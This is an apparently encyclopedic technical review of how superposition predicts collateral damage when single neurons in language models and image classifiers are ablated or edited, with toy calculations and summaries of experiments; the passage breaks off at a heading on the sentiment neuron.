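# Collateral damage from ablating or editing individual neurons under superposition

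## Neurons, features and ways of intervening on them

Collateral damage is any change in a neural network's behaviour that an intervention causes outside its target. For example, switching off part of a language model to remove a fact may also make the model worse at French. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect such damage. It holds that networks represent more features of their input than they have neurons, so features must share neurons, and changing one neuron should affect every feature that shares it. How much this happens in trained language models has to be tested, and experiments differ in what they change, how they change it and how they measure the damage.

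### Neurons and hidden coordinates

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so a later layer receives the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

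A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP. Neuron number i has a vector of input weights, which it multiplies with the stream to get a single number, and a nonlinear function turns that number into the neuron's activation, aᵢ. The neuron then adds its output vector, vᵢ, to the stream, scaled by the activation. For the whole block:

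output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + a constant

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading a neuron's input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. Newer models compute the activation by multiplying two readings of the residual stream, but the layer's output is still a sum of output vectors weighted by their activations, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. A neuron therefore affects the rest of the model only through the term aᵢvᵢ, its activation times its output vector.

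Many papers also use "neuron" in a broader sense. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the word to a single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, a layer of BERT base, a Google language model from 2018, has 768 neurons. These are entries of the vector that passes between layers, so "hidden coordinates" is a safer name for them. The MLP inside the same layer has 3,072 neurons in the narrower sense.

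Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, so the architecture singles out that neuron's axis. The residual stream has no such special axes. One could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically even though every hidden coordinate had a new meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output. An experiment that disturbs a hidden coordinate is therefore weak evidence about neurons.

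### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". Nobody has a sharper definition that satisfies everyone; Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three and committed firmly to none. What researchers do mostly share is a picture of how networks store features. In this linear picture an activation vector h is a weighted sum:

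h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input, and wᵢ is its direction, which usually has nonzero entries for many neurons. A later layer can read the feature back by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ.

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features, each either present or absent, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means that the first feature is present, and a negative value means that the second is. The reading fails only when both are present, and if each occurs independently on one input in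 a thousand, that happens on one input in a million. Rare features can therefore share space with few errors, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature direction has a nonzero entry for at least one neuron, so at least two features must share a neuron.

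Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not imply superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues use this 45-degree rotation to argue that superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, whereas polysemanticity depends on where the neuron axes lie relative to them. A neuron can also appear polysemantic because of the computation it is part of. A network can multiply two quantities x and y by squaring x + y and x − y, subtracting the second square from the first, and dividing by four. A neuron that responds to x + y will appear polysemantic to an experimenter who varies x and y separately, though the computation has only two inputs. Or the neuron may track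 one concept that the observer lacks. A detector that responds to whales and bats but not to sharks and birds appears polysemantic to anyone without the concept of a mammal.

Ablating a single neuron can cause collateral damage even without superposition. In the rotated example, switching off the first neuron changes the readout of the first feature to (f₁ − f₂)/2, so half of the first feature is lost and the second contaminates what remains. Such damage shows that features share neurons, but it does not show whether there are more features than neurons. If the feature directions are orthogonal, intervening along the right direction can change one feature without affecting the others. Under superposition, even the right direction overlaps with those of other features, so removing it also removes part of them.

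### Ways of intervening

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero and so deletes the term aᵢvᵢ. Zero is arbitrary, since a neuron's usual activation may be far from it. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over some dataset, so the neuron contributes the same amount for every input. This stays closer to normal operation but removes less, because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, it deletes only the information that varies across the chosen dataset. For example, if every text in that dataset is French, an activation that signals French survives.

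Zero ablation and mean ablation can each do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component contributed. Spoofing happens when the replacement value is misleading, because it resembles the value for a different input or clashes with the rest of the network's state. To estimate the share of each, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sentences where it must work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much extra error as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the shares may well differ for single neurons, but the result shows that a large drop in performance after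 zero ablation can reflect spoofing as well as lost information. In image-recognition networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation.

Ablation acts while the model runs, whereas an edit to a neuron's output weights is permanent. Replacing the output weights vᵢ with vᵢ + δ, for a chosen vector δ, shifts the MLP's output by aᵢδ on every input. The shift is zero when the neuron is silent, but it also occurs when the neuron is active for a reason unrelated to the edit. Setting vᵢ to zero is equivalent to permanent zero ablation. A rank-one edit generalises this. The editor picks a vector u in the space of neuron activations and changes the weights so that the output shifts by (u · a)δ, where a is the vector of all activations in the block. If u points along one neuron's axis, this is a single-neuron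 edit; if u has entries for many neurons, the edit responds to a pattern across them. Editing through a neuron and editing along a direction can therefore change the same weight matrix and differ only in u.

Direction ablation edits the activation vector. Given a feature direction w of length one, it replaces h with h − (h · w)w and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The experimenter first has to find w. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction for sentiment, for example by subtracting the average activation for negative words from the average for positive words. Five methods gave similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that the direction is not an artifact of the method used to find it.

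An interchange intervention, or activation patching, replaces a value in one run of a model with the value from a run on another input. The value can be that of a neuron, a group of neurons or just the component along a direction. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such tests, gives the example of a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, records the value of the supposed "continent" feature and inserts it into the Paris run. If the model now outputs "Asia", the feature has a causal role in the answer. If the model still outputs French as the language spoken in Paris, the intervention has not affected language. Spoofing is less of a concern because the model really produces the inserted value, but the mixture of two runs may still be a state that no single input would produce. Tigges and colleagues swapped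 only the sentiment component in Pythia-1.4B, using the best of their directions, and reversed the model's sentiment prediction on 53.5% of pairs of film-review phrases, against 0.6% for a random direction.

Many recent experiments take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each learned direction will match one feature.

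### Measuring collateral damage

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes its target and leaves everything else unchanged. People who edit facts in language models also call it locality, and they usually test it on neighbouring facts. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a neighbouring prompt might ask where the Louvre is. The standard neighbourhood score counts how often the edited model still gives the correct answer ("Paris") a higher probability than the newly inserted one ("Rome"). This test is lenient, because the model passes even if the probability of "Paris" falls from 90% to 5%, as long as "Rome" is lower, say at 1%. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) therefore added the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model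 Editing Properly?* (2026) again recommended KL divergence as a baseline, along with a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the model's most likely tokens before and after the edit.

A specificity score alone makes weak interventions look better than they are. Huang and colleagues average how often the target attribute changes as intended with how often other attributes stay the same. An intervention that does nothing scores close to zero on the first measure and one on the second, so its average is about one half.

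Ablation can also cause general damage, so it is sensible to compare the drop on the target with the average drop elsewhere. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead compare the effects of different ablations on the same task. They measure how much accuracy a task loses when they ablate the components selected for it, then subtract its average loss when they ablate the components selected for other tasks. They call the difference the specificity gap. Across six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, the gap for attention heads and whole MLP blocks was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Without the subtraction, the loss from ablating a task's own components would have suggested that they were specific to that task, although ablating another task's components caused nearly as much loss.

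For side effects with no obvious neighbour, the usual measure is perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token, so higher is worse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) recommends it as a quick check on edited models because it correlates with performance on other tasks. It is reasonable for detecting collapse but poor at detecting the damage expected under superposition, which may fall on features that rarely occur. For example, if a feature matters for one token in 10,000, and an edit divides the probability of the right token by about 150 in those places, the model has nearly lost an ability. Yet the average negative log-probability rises by only 0.0005, which raises a perplexity of 20 to 20.01.

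Overall measures can miss damage to rare abilities in practice too. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Models with the same perplexity signal differed twelvefold in the share of rare-word definitions they lost, though the damage came from quantization rather than a neuron edit. Overall accuracy has the same limitation in image networks. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes work that instead measured the largest accuracy drop for any one class of image after removing a unit. It found that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many others were unimportant. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) recount the old observation that networks degrade gracefully when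 someone disables units at random. This gradual overall decline is equally consistent with single units hardly mattering and with each unit mattering a great deal to a few rare things.

The experiments test whether changing one neuron disturbs everything that shares it, and whether feature directions do better. Superposition suggests yes to the first and a qualified yes to the second, but both need testing. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a set roughly as compact as those built from SAE features. Ye and colleagues found that neurons and SAE features scored in a similar range on a set of interpretability tests. But the few neurons that account for one computation may take part in many others, so changing them may still cause collateral damage. A fair comparison also has to hold the effect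 on the target equal, because a weak intervention does little collateral damage even if it is imprecise.

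## What superposition predicts when one neuron is changed

The linear picture of features is enough to calculate how much damage changing one neuron should do. Let a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … be the activations of one MLP block with n neurons and d features, where every direction wᵢ has unit length and wⱼᵢ is its entry for neuron j. A later layer reads feature i as a · wᵢ. For now, the calculation ignores any nonlinear function the later layer applies to its readings.

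### How much each feature loses

If only feature i is active, neuron j has activation fᵢwⱼᵢ. The dot product multiplies this by wⱼᵢ again, so neuron j contributes fᵢwⱼᵢ² to the reading. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to one, so wⱼᵢ² is the share of feature i that passes through neuron j. Zeroing the neuron removes the corresponding share of every feature.

Direction ablation follows the same rule. If an experimenter removes the direction wₜ of a target feature t, feature i loses the share (wᵢ · wₜ)², the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. This share is 1 for the target itself and 0 for any feature at right angles to it. Zeroing a neuron is the special case in which the removed direction is the neuron's own axis, which usually differs from the target feature's direction.

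If the feature directions are random, each of the n neurons carries 1/n of a feature on average. In BERT base, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, that is 0.03%. Zeroing one neuron would remove an average of 0.03% of every feature, including the target feature the experimenter wanted to remove. Direction ablation would remove all of the target and an average of 0.03% of each other feature. Zeroing more neurons would remove more of the target, but if the features are spread evenly over the whole layer, removing half of the target this way also removes half of every other feature.

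Each feature's losses sum to one across the n neurons, so zeroing one neuron removes an average total of d/n features' worth of signal from the d features. Without superposition, this total is never more than one, because the squared cosines between any direction and a set of directions at right angles to each other sum to at most one. The total is exactly one for the two features at 45 degrees to their neurons, and it averages ten with 1,000 features in 100 neurons. An experimenter who knew all the feature directions could use this total to distinguish superposition from a mere rotation of the features away from the neuron axes.

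Ablating a feature's direction instead of a neuron still damages other features. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on overlap: for d unit vectors in n dimensions, the squared dot products of all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least d(d − n)/n. Dividing by d shows that ablating one feature's direction causes an average total loss of at least d/n − 1 across the other features, where a loss of 1 means removing one feature completely. In a layer with 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that total is at least nine. The advantage of ablating the feature's direction is that it removes the target feature completely.

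There is some evidence that overlaps in language models are about as small as the random estimate predicts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the vectors that four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) use to score tokens at the output. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to one over the width of the residual stream. These vectors are not in the space of MLP neurons, so the result supports the estimate only indirectly. In their toy networks, rarer features had larger overlaps than common ones, so ablating the direction of a rare feature may do more damage than the 1/n estimate predicts.

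### Three features in two neurons

Place three features in the plane of two neurons, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are −½, 1 and −½. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 0, 1 and 0, so the later layer recovers the feature exactly. (The example allows negative activations, which a ReLU neuron cannot have. One can think of them as values below the neuron's average, in which case setting them to zero corresponds to mean ablation.)

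Zeroing the second neuron doesn't affect the first feature, which has no entry there. The other two features each lose (√3/2)² = ¾ of their reading. Each is left with an activation of −½ on the first neuron, so no later layer can tell them apart. When only the second feature is active, the readings after the ReLU are 0, ¼ and ¼. The second feature's reading is a quarter of its correct value, and the third feature has an equally strong reading even though it is absent. The share formula alone does not account for this false signal. When several features may be active, zeroing neuron j changes the reading of feature i by −wⱼᵢaⱼ, which can also create a signal for an absent feature.

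Ablating the second feature's direction instead removes that feature and reduces each of the others by ¼. If the first feature is active, the readings become ¾, 0 and −¾, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The first and third features are weaker, but the layer can still tell them apart. Both operations remove 1½ features' worth in total, which is d/n for this layer, but zeroing the neuron splits that loss evenly between two features and leaves neither usable.

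Zeroing the first neuron, by contrast, removes the whole first feature and reduces each of the others by ¼. This is the same result as ablating the first feature's direction, because that feature lies exactly along the neuron's axis. How well ablating a neuron works thus depends on the angle between the neuron's axis and the target feature.

Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this one in trained toy networks, along with tetrahedra, pentagons and pairs of features that point in opposite directions. They measured how much room a feature gets by its dimensionality, D. For directions of length one, D is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. The collateral loss from ablating the feature's direction is 1/D − 1, which is a third of a feature for the tetrahedron (D = ¾), half for the triangle (D = ⅔) and one and a half for the pentagon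 (D = ⅖). For an opposite pair (D = ½), it is one whole feature, because ablating either direction deletes both.

The toy networks arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of conditions, so this is a real limit on direction ablation. If features are never negative, the experimenter can partly avoid the problem by removing the component along wₜ only when it is positive. The opposite feature is then left intact whenever it occurs without the target. In the triangle, the other two features would also lose nothing when they occur alone.

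### A thousand features in a hundred neurons

For a larger example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 1,000 features, and each feature uses four neurons chosen at random, with entries of +½ or −½. Each neuron then carries about 1,000 × 4/100 = 40 features. Zeroing one neuron removes a quarter of each of those features, which adds up to the equivalent of about ten whole features.

An experimenter who wants to remove one feature entirely must zero all four of its neurons. The chance that another feature avoids all four is (96 × 95 × 94 × 93)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or about 85%, so the operation touches about 153 of the other 999 features. The loss depends on how many neurons a feature shares with the target:

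| Neurons shared with the target | Number of other features | Loss if the four neurons are zeroed | Loss if the direction is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 846 | none | none |
| 1 | 146 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/2 | 1/4 or none, depending on signs |

On average, fewer than one feature shares three or four neurons with the target. In total, zeroing the four neurons does about 40 features' worth of collateral damage, while ablating the direction does about ten. The ratio is four because each feature uses four neurons. More generally, if each feature is spread evenly over k neurons, removing a feature by zeroing its neurons does about k times as much collateral damage as ablating its direction.

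The ratio is the same when both interventions remove the same amount of the target. Zeroing one of the four neurons removes a quarter of the target and does ten units of damage to the other features. Subtracting a quarter of the component along the target's direction also removes a quarter of the target, but does only 2.5 units of damage. Subtracting along the direction does less damage here because it uses the signs and proportions of all four entries, not because it is a weaker intervention.

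Both methods affect nearly the same features. The direction method leaves unaffected only a few features that share two neurons with opposite signs, so most of the 153 are still damaged. An experiment that only counted affected features would show almost no difference between the methods.

### Changing a neuron's output weights

An edit to the weights has a different effect on weak overlaps. Adding δ to neuron j's output vector shifts the block's output by aⱼδ, which in terms of features is

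aⱼδ = (f₁wⱼ₁ + f₂wⱼ₂ + f₃wⱼ₃ + …)δ

Feature i therefore triggers the edit in proportion to wⱼᵢ, whereas ablation would remove a share wⱼᵢ² of the feature, so an overlap too small to matter for ablation can still matter for editing. For example, a feature whose entry for the neuron is a tenth of the target's loses only a hundredth of the share that the target loses when the neuron is zeroed, but it triggers the edit a tenth as strongly as the target does.

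In the layer with 1,000 features, an editor might want the output to shift by a vector s whenever the target feature is active with strength 1. The target activates each of its neurons with only ±½, so an editor who uses a single neuron must change that neuron's output vector by 2s or −2s. About 40 other features also use that neuron with entries of ±½, so at the same strength each shifts the output by as much as the target does, about half of them in the opposite direction. If the editor instead makes a rank-one edit along the target's direction, the 146 features that share one neuron with the target shift the output by only a quarter of s, and three or four of those that share two neurons shift it by half of s. Measured by the sum of squared shifts, the neuron edit again does four times as much damage as the rank-one edit.

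The contrast is much larger when features are random directions across a wide layer. With 3,072 neurons, a typical entry in a feature's direction is about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%. To get the full effect from one neuron, the editor has to multiply s by about 55, and then almost any other active feature shifts the output by an amount comparable to the intended edit. With a rank-one edit along the target's direction, another active feature typically shifts the output by about 1.8% of the intended edit. These shifts can add up when many features are active at once or when someone makes many edits to the same matrix.

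Individual weights have the same problem, because the neurons at both ends can each represent several features. In an example from AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, two connected neurons represent five features each, so the one weight between them governs 25 connections between features. With 40 features per neuron, it would govern 1,600. The network can't set these connections separately, so many of them are probably side effects of useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these side effects, called interference weights, as a central obstacle to describing what a whole network computes, as opposed to what it does on one input.

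### Networks that compute with shared neurons

Besides storing features for later layers to read, an MLP's neurons compute new features, and one neuron can help compute several. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Each absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network could handle only 20 inputs without sharing neurons between them. Each neuron represented a single input when inputs were often nonzero, but when they were rarely nonzero, the network shared neurons between inputs and handled more than 20.

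Some of those neurons had a role that the share formula does not capture. In one recurring pattern, a neuron reads two inputs with unequal weights, such as 2 and −½, and passes its activation to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the first input is 1, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives a false signal of 4. A second neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first input would cause this false signal, and the output's ReLU sets any negative result to zero. If an experimenter zeroed this second neuron, the false signal of 4 should appear in the second output. The experimenter would see a large error there and might conclude that the neuron helped to compute that output, when its role was to block interference from the first input.

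A layer can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with its width, but computing them requires more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. At that limit there are n/log n features per neuron, so the average total loss from zeroing one neuron could still grow almost in proportion to the layer's width. The bound applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in the class, such as any list of logical ANDs of input pairs. A network built for one particular task may need fewer neurons.

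*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit design for computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Each ReLU neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of them are on. A later layer computes the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons that read both inputs. A neuron that reads 20 inputs therefore contributes to 190 ANDs. If each average includes 100 neurons, zeroing one of them reduces each of its 190 outputs by about 1%.

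This damage affects many computations, but each only slightly, and the same design includes layers that remove it. Small errors would otherwise build up from one layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues added error-correction layers that push slightly wrong values back to the correct ones. This lets a deep network of width n imitate a circuit of width roughly n^1.5. The layers correct small errors whether they come from interference or from an experimenter's intervention. A deep network that computes in superposition may therefore show almost no effect when someone zeroes one neuron, even though that neuron takes part in hundreds of computations.

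Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network instead of building one by hand. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each nonzero 2% of the time. With the usual squared-error loss, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. In every pair they tried, moving one input's activation pattern onto another's neurons made the second input's output the strongest, so the choice of neurons identified the input.

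For this network, the share formula predicts that zeroing one neuron removes roughly 18% of the signal for each of about 11 inputs, or two inputs' worth in total (100 inputs divided by 50 neurons). Zeroing all of one input's neurons should weaken roughly half of the other 99 inputs. The network trained on squared error has the same size and task, but it can give each of the 50 functions it computes its own neuron, so zeroing one of those neurons should delete only one function.

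Sharing neurons also made the trained network less accurate even before any ablation. An active input leaked through shared neurons into the outputs for inactive inputs, and the network kept this leakage small by shrinking all its outputs. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, whereas a perfect ReLU has a slope of 1. It is uncertain whether language models share neurons to this extent, since they differ from these small networks in both loss and task.

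### When the damage should be small

The most general reason the damage is small is that features are rarely active. In the layer with 1,000 features, suppose that each is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others. Zeroing a neuron then changes nothing on about 96% of inputs, because none of the 40 features that use it are active. On most of the remaining inputs, one feature loses a quarter of its strength. Some features in language models must be far rarer than this, since Elhage and colleagues mention that models know about people who are not widely known, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

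In a layer of n neurons, zeroing one removes an average of 1/n of each feature, taken over all neurons, whether the layer has ten features or ten million. Adding features increases the number that each neuron affects but doesn't change this average. The average is therefore small and doesn't show how many features a neuron affects, which is another reason to test features one by one instead of relying on averages.

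The choice of features to test matters. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles when there was room, whereas features that seldom occurred together were more likely to overlap. If language models behave similarly, ablation should often damage features unrelated to the target, and tests on related facts may miss this damage. But when there was less room, the toy networks placed correlated features close together, and when there was even less, they merged them. Under these conditions, ablation could damage related features the most.

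Damage should also be small when a feature lies along a neuron's axis. Architectures that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron encourage this, and in the absolute-value network the most important features tended to get their own neurons. Other neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Zeroing a neuron removes a share of each feature equal to the square of its entry, so if the entries are 0.9 for the main feature and 0.2 for a minor one, it removes 81% of the first and 4% of the second. Ablation would make the neuron look almost perfectly specific. A weight edit would show more collateral damage, since the minor feature would trigger the edit at 22% of the main feature's strength.

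Language models seem to contain both kinds of representation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text or Go code. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases. Three of these responded to "social security". None identified the phrase reliably on its own, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. If the three contribute equally, zeroing one should remove a third of that signal and part of whatever else that neuron helps represent.

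Phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one phrase of a given length can end at any position, so two of the same length are never present there at once. The weights also suggested sharing, since the combination of large input weights and negative biases expected from superposition was most pronounced in the first quarter of the MLP layers. Changing a single neuron in those layers should therefore cause the broadest collateral damage. Changing a context neuron should cause the narrowest, although Gurnee and colleagues warn that a neuron may respond to other features too rare to show up in a sample.

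Finally, nonlinear functions can filter out small changes. A ReLU with a negative bias removes any reading below a threshold, but also weakens the readings above it. A later layer that only has to detect whether a feature is present can filter out more of the damage, for example by counting any reading above ½ as present. In the layer with 1,000 features, zeroing a feature's four neurons would then do no harm to the 146 features that lose a quarter of their reading, provided they occur alone at full strength. Only the seven or so that lose half would be at risk. The remaining damage is hard to extrapolate, because two ablations that are harmless separately can together push a reading below the threshold.

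Language models absorb small disturbances, but the evidence that they specifically filter interference is modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual-stream vector in an early layer of six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect. They then tested whether the models were more sensitive to likely feature directions than to mixtures of two such directions, as they should be if later layers keep features and discard interference. The likely feature directions included differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

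They summarised the answer as an exponent, which is 2 if mixtures have the same effect as pure directions and higher if mixtures have less. Its median was 2.3 for the directions from matched prompts, and it stayed close to 2 for random directions. An exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. The true preference for pure directions may be stronger, because the directions from matched prompts were only approximations. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12% to 15%. They also allow that the insensitivity to small changes may be a general robustness unrelated to error correction.

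Zeroing neuron j shifts the residual stream by −aⱼvⱼ. If that term is small compared with the stream, the model's later computation may barely change, regardless of which features the neuron carries. Separately, later layers may compensate for the missing component. Superposition is therefore compatible with many ablations having no apparent effect. Collateral damage should be easiest to detect when the neuron's contribution is large, the test includes the rare features that share the neuron, and a small change in the residual stream is enough to disrupt how those features are read out.

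## Ablating single neurons in trained networks

Image classifiers are convenient for testing the prediction because every test image has a class label, so an experimenter can remove one unit and measure the effect on each class separately. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations. Ablating the unit removes the entire map.

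### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then zeroed units one at a time in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

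Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. However, they measured damage by the loss on the whole test set, so they could not separate damage to a unit's preferred class from damage to the other classes.

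Another of their experiments bears more directly on superposition. They trained networks of the same size on correct labels and on shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise, and then zeroed more and more units. The networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images faster. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because memorising should take up more of a network's capacity, which makes a random ablation more likely to remove something in use. The result fits the idea that crowded neurons are riskier to remove. But the average share of each feature that passes through a neuron does not depend on how many features there are, so the reason may instead be that memorised labels depend on narrow margins, which even a small disturbance can overturn.

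Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit ablations and recorded accuracy for every class, so they did measure damage outside the target. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Zeroing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

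Overall accuracy barely changes because each class is only 1/365 of the test. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower it by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. The other 363 classes lose an average of about 0.1 points each, which accounts for the remaining 0.1. The bed unit was fairly typical. In the last convolutional layer, no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units, ablation lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

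Chance inflates the largest of 365 drops, especially with only 200 test images per class. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activation space, zeroed one coordinate and rotated the space back. The worst-hit class lost less than it did when they zeroed a unit. In the linear picture, ablating each direction in a complete perpendicular set removes the same total signal on average, however the set is rotated. The larger drops from ablating units therefore suggest that the loss is concentrated on fewer features, as expected if units lie closer than random directions to the features that particular classes depend on.

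These results also explain the weak correlations that Morcos and colleagues found. Ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but did more damage to the worst-hit class. Given only a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, a simple classifier correctly predicted which class the ablation would hurt most for 38% of units in networks it had not seen during training.

Superposition probably does not cause much of this damage. The classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the ablated unit responded to. For example, ablating the waterfall unit also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs, which look similar. The simplest explanation is that several classes use one feature and lose it together. Accuracy on a few unrelated classes rose slightly after an ablation. The unit could have been interfering with those classes, but a single test image changes a class's accuracy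 by half a percentage point, so small gains may be noise. Accuracy per class is also a coarse test, since a unit could carry several unrelated features that each matter for only a few images in a class.

Training affects how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's units at each step. Ablating one unit there then did much less harm to the class it affected most. The network was also about 2% less accurate, and units in the previous layer became more important for single classes.

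Ablating units one at a time can also miss what they do together, since removing either of two units that do the same job may have no effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as one reason that ablation studies can mislead. It instead penalised selectivity during training to see whether the network still learned its task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the outcome: networks do not need to learn class-selective units, and learning them sometimes makes performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. These training experiments test whether a network needs selective units, not what else breaks when someone removes one.

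### The sentiment neuron

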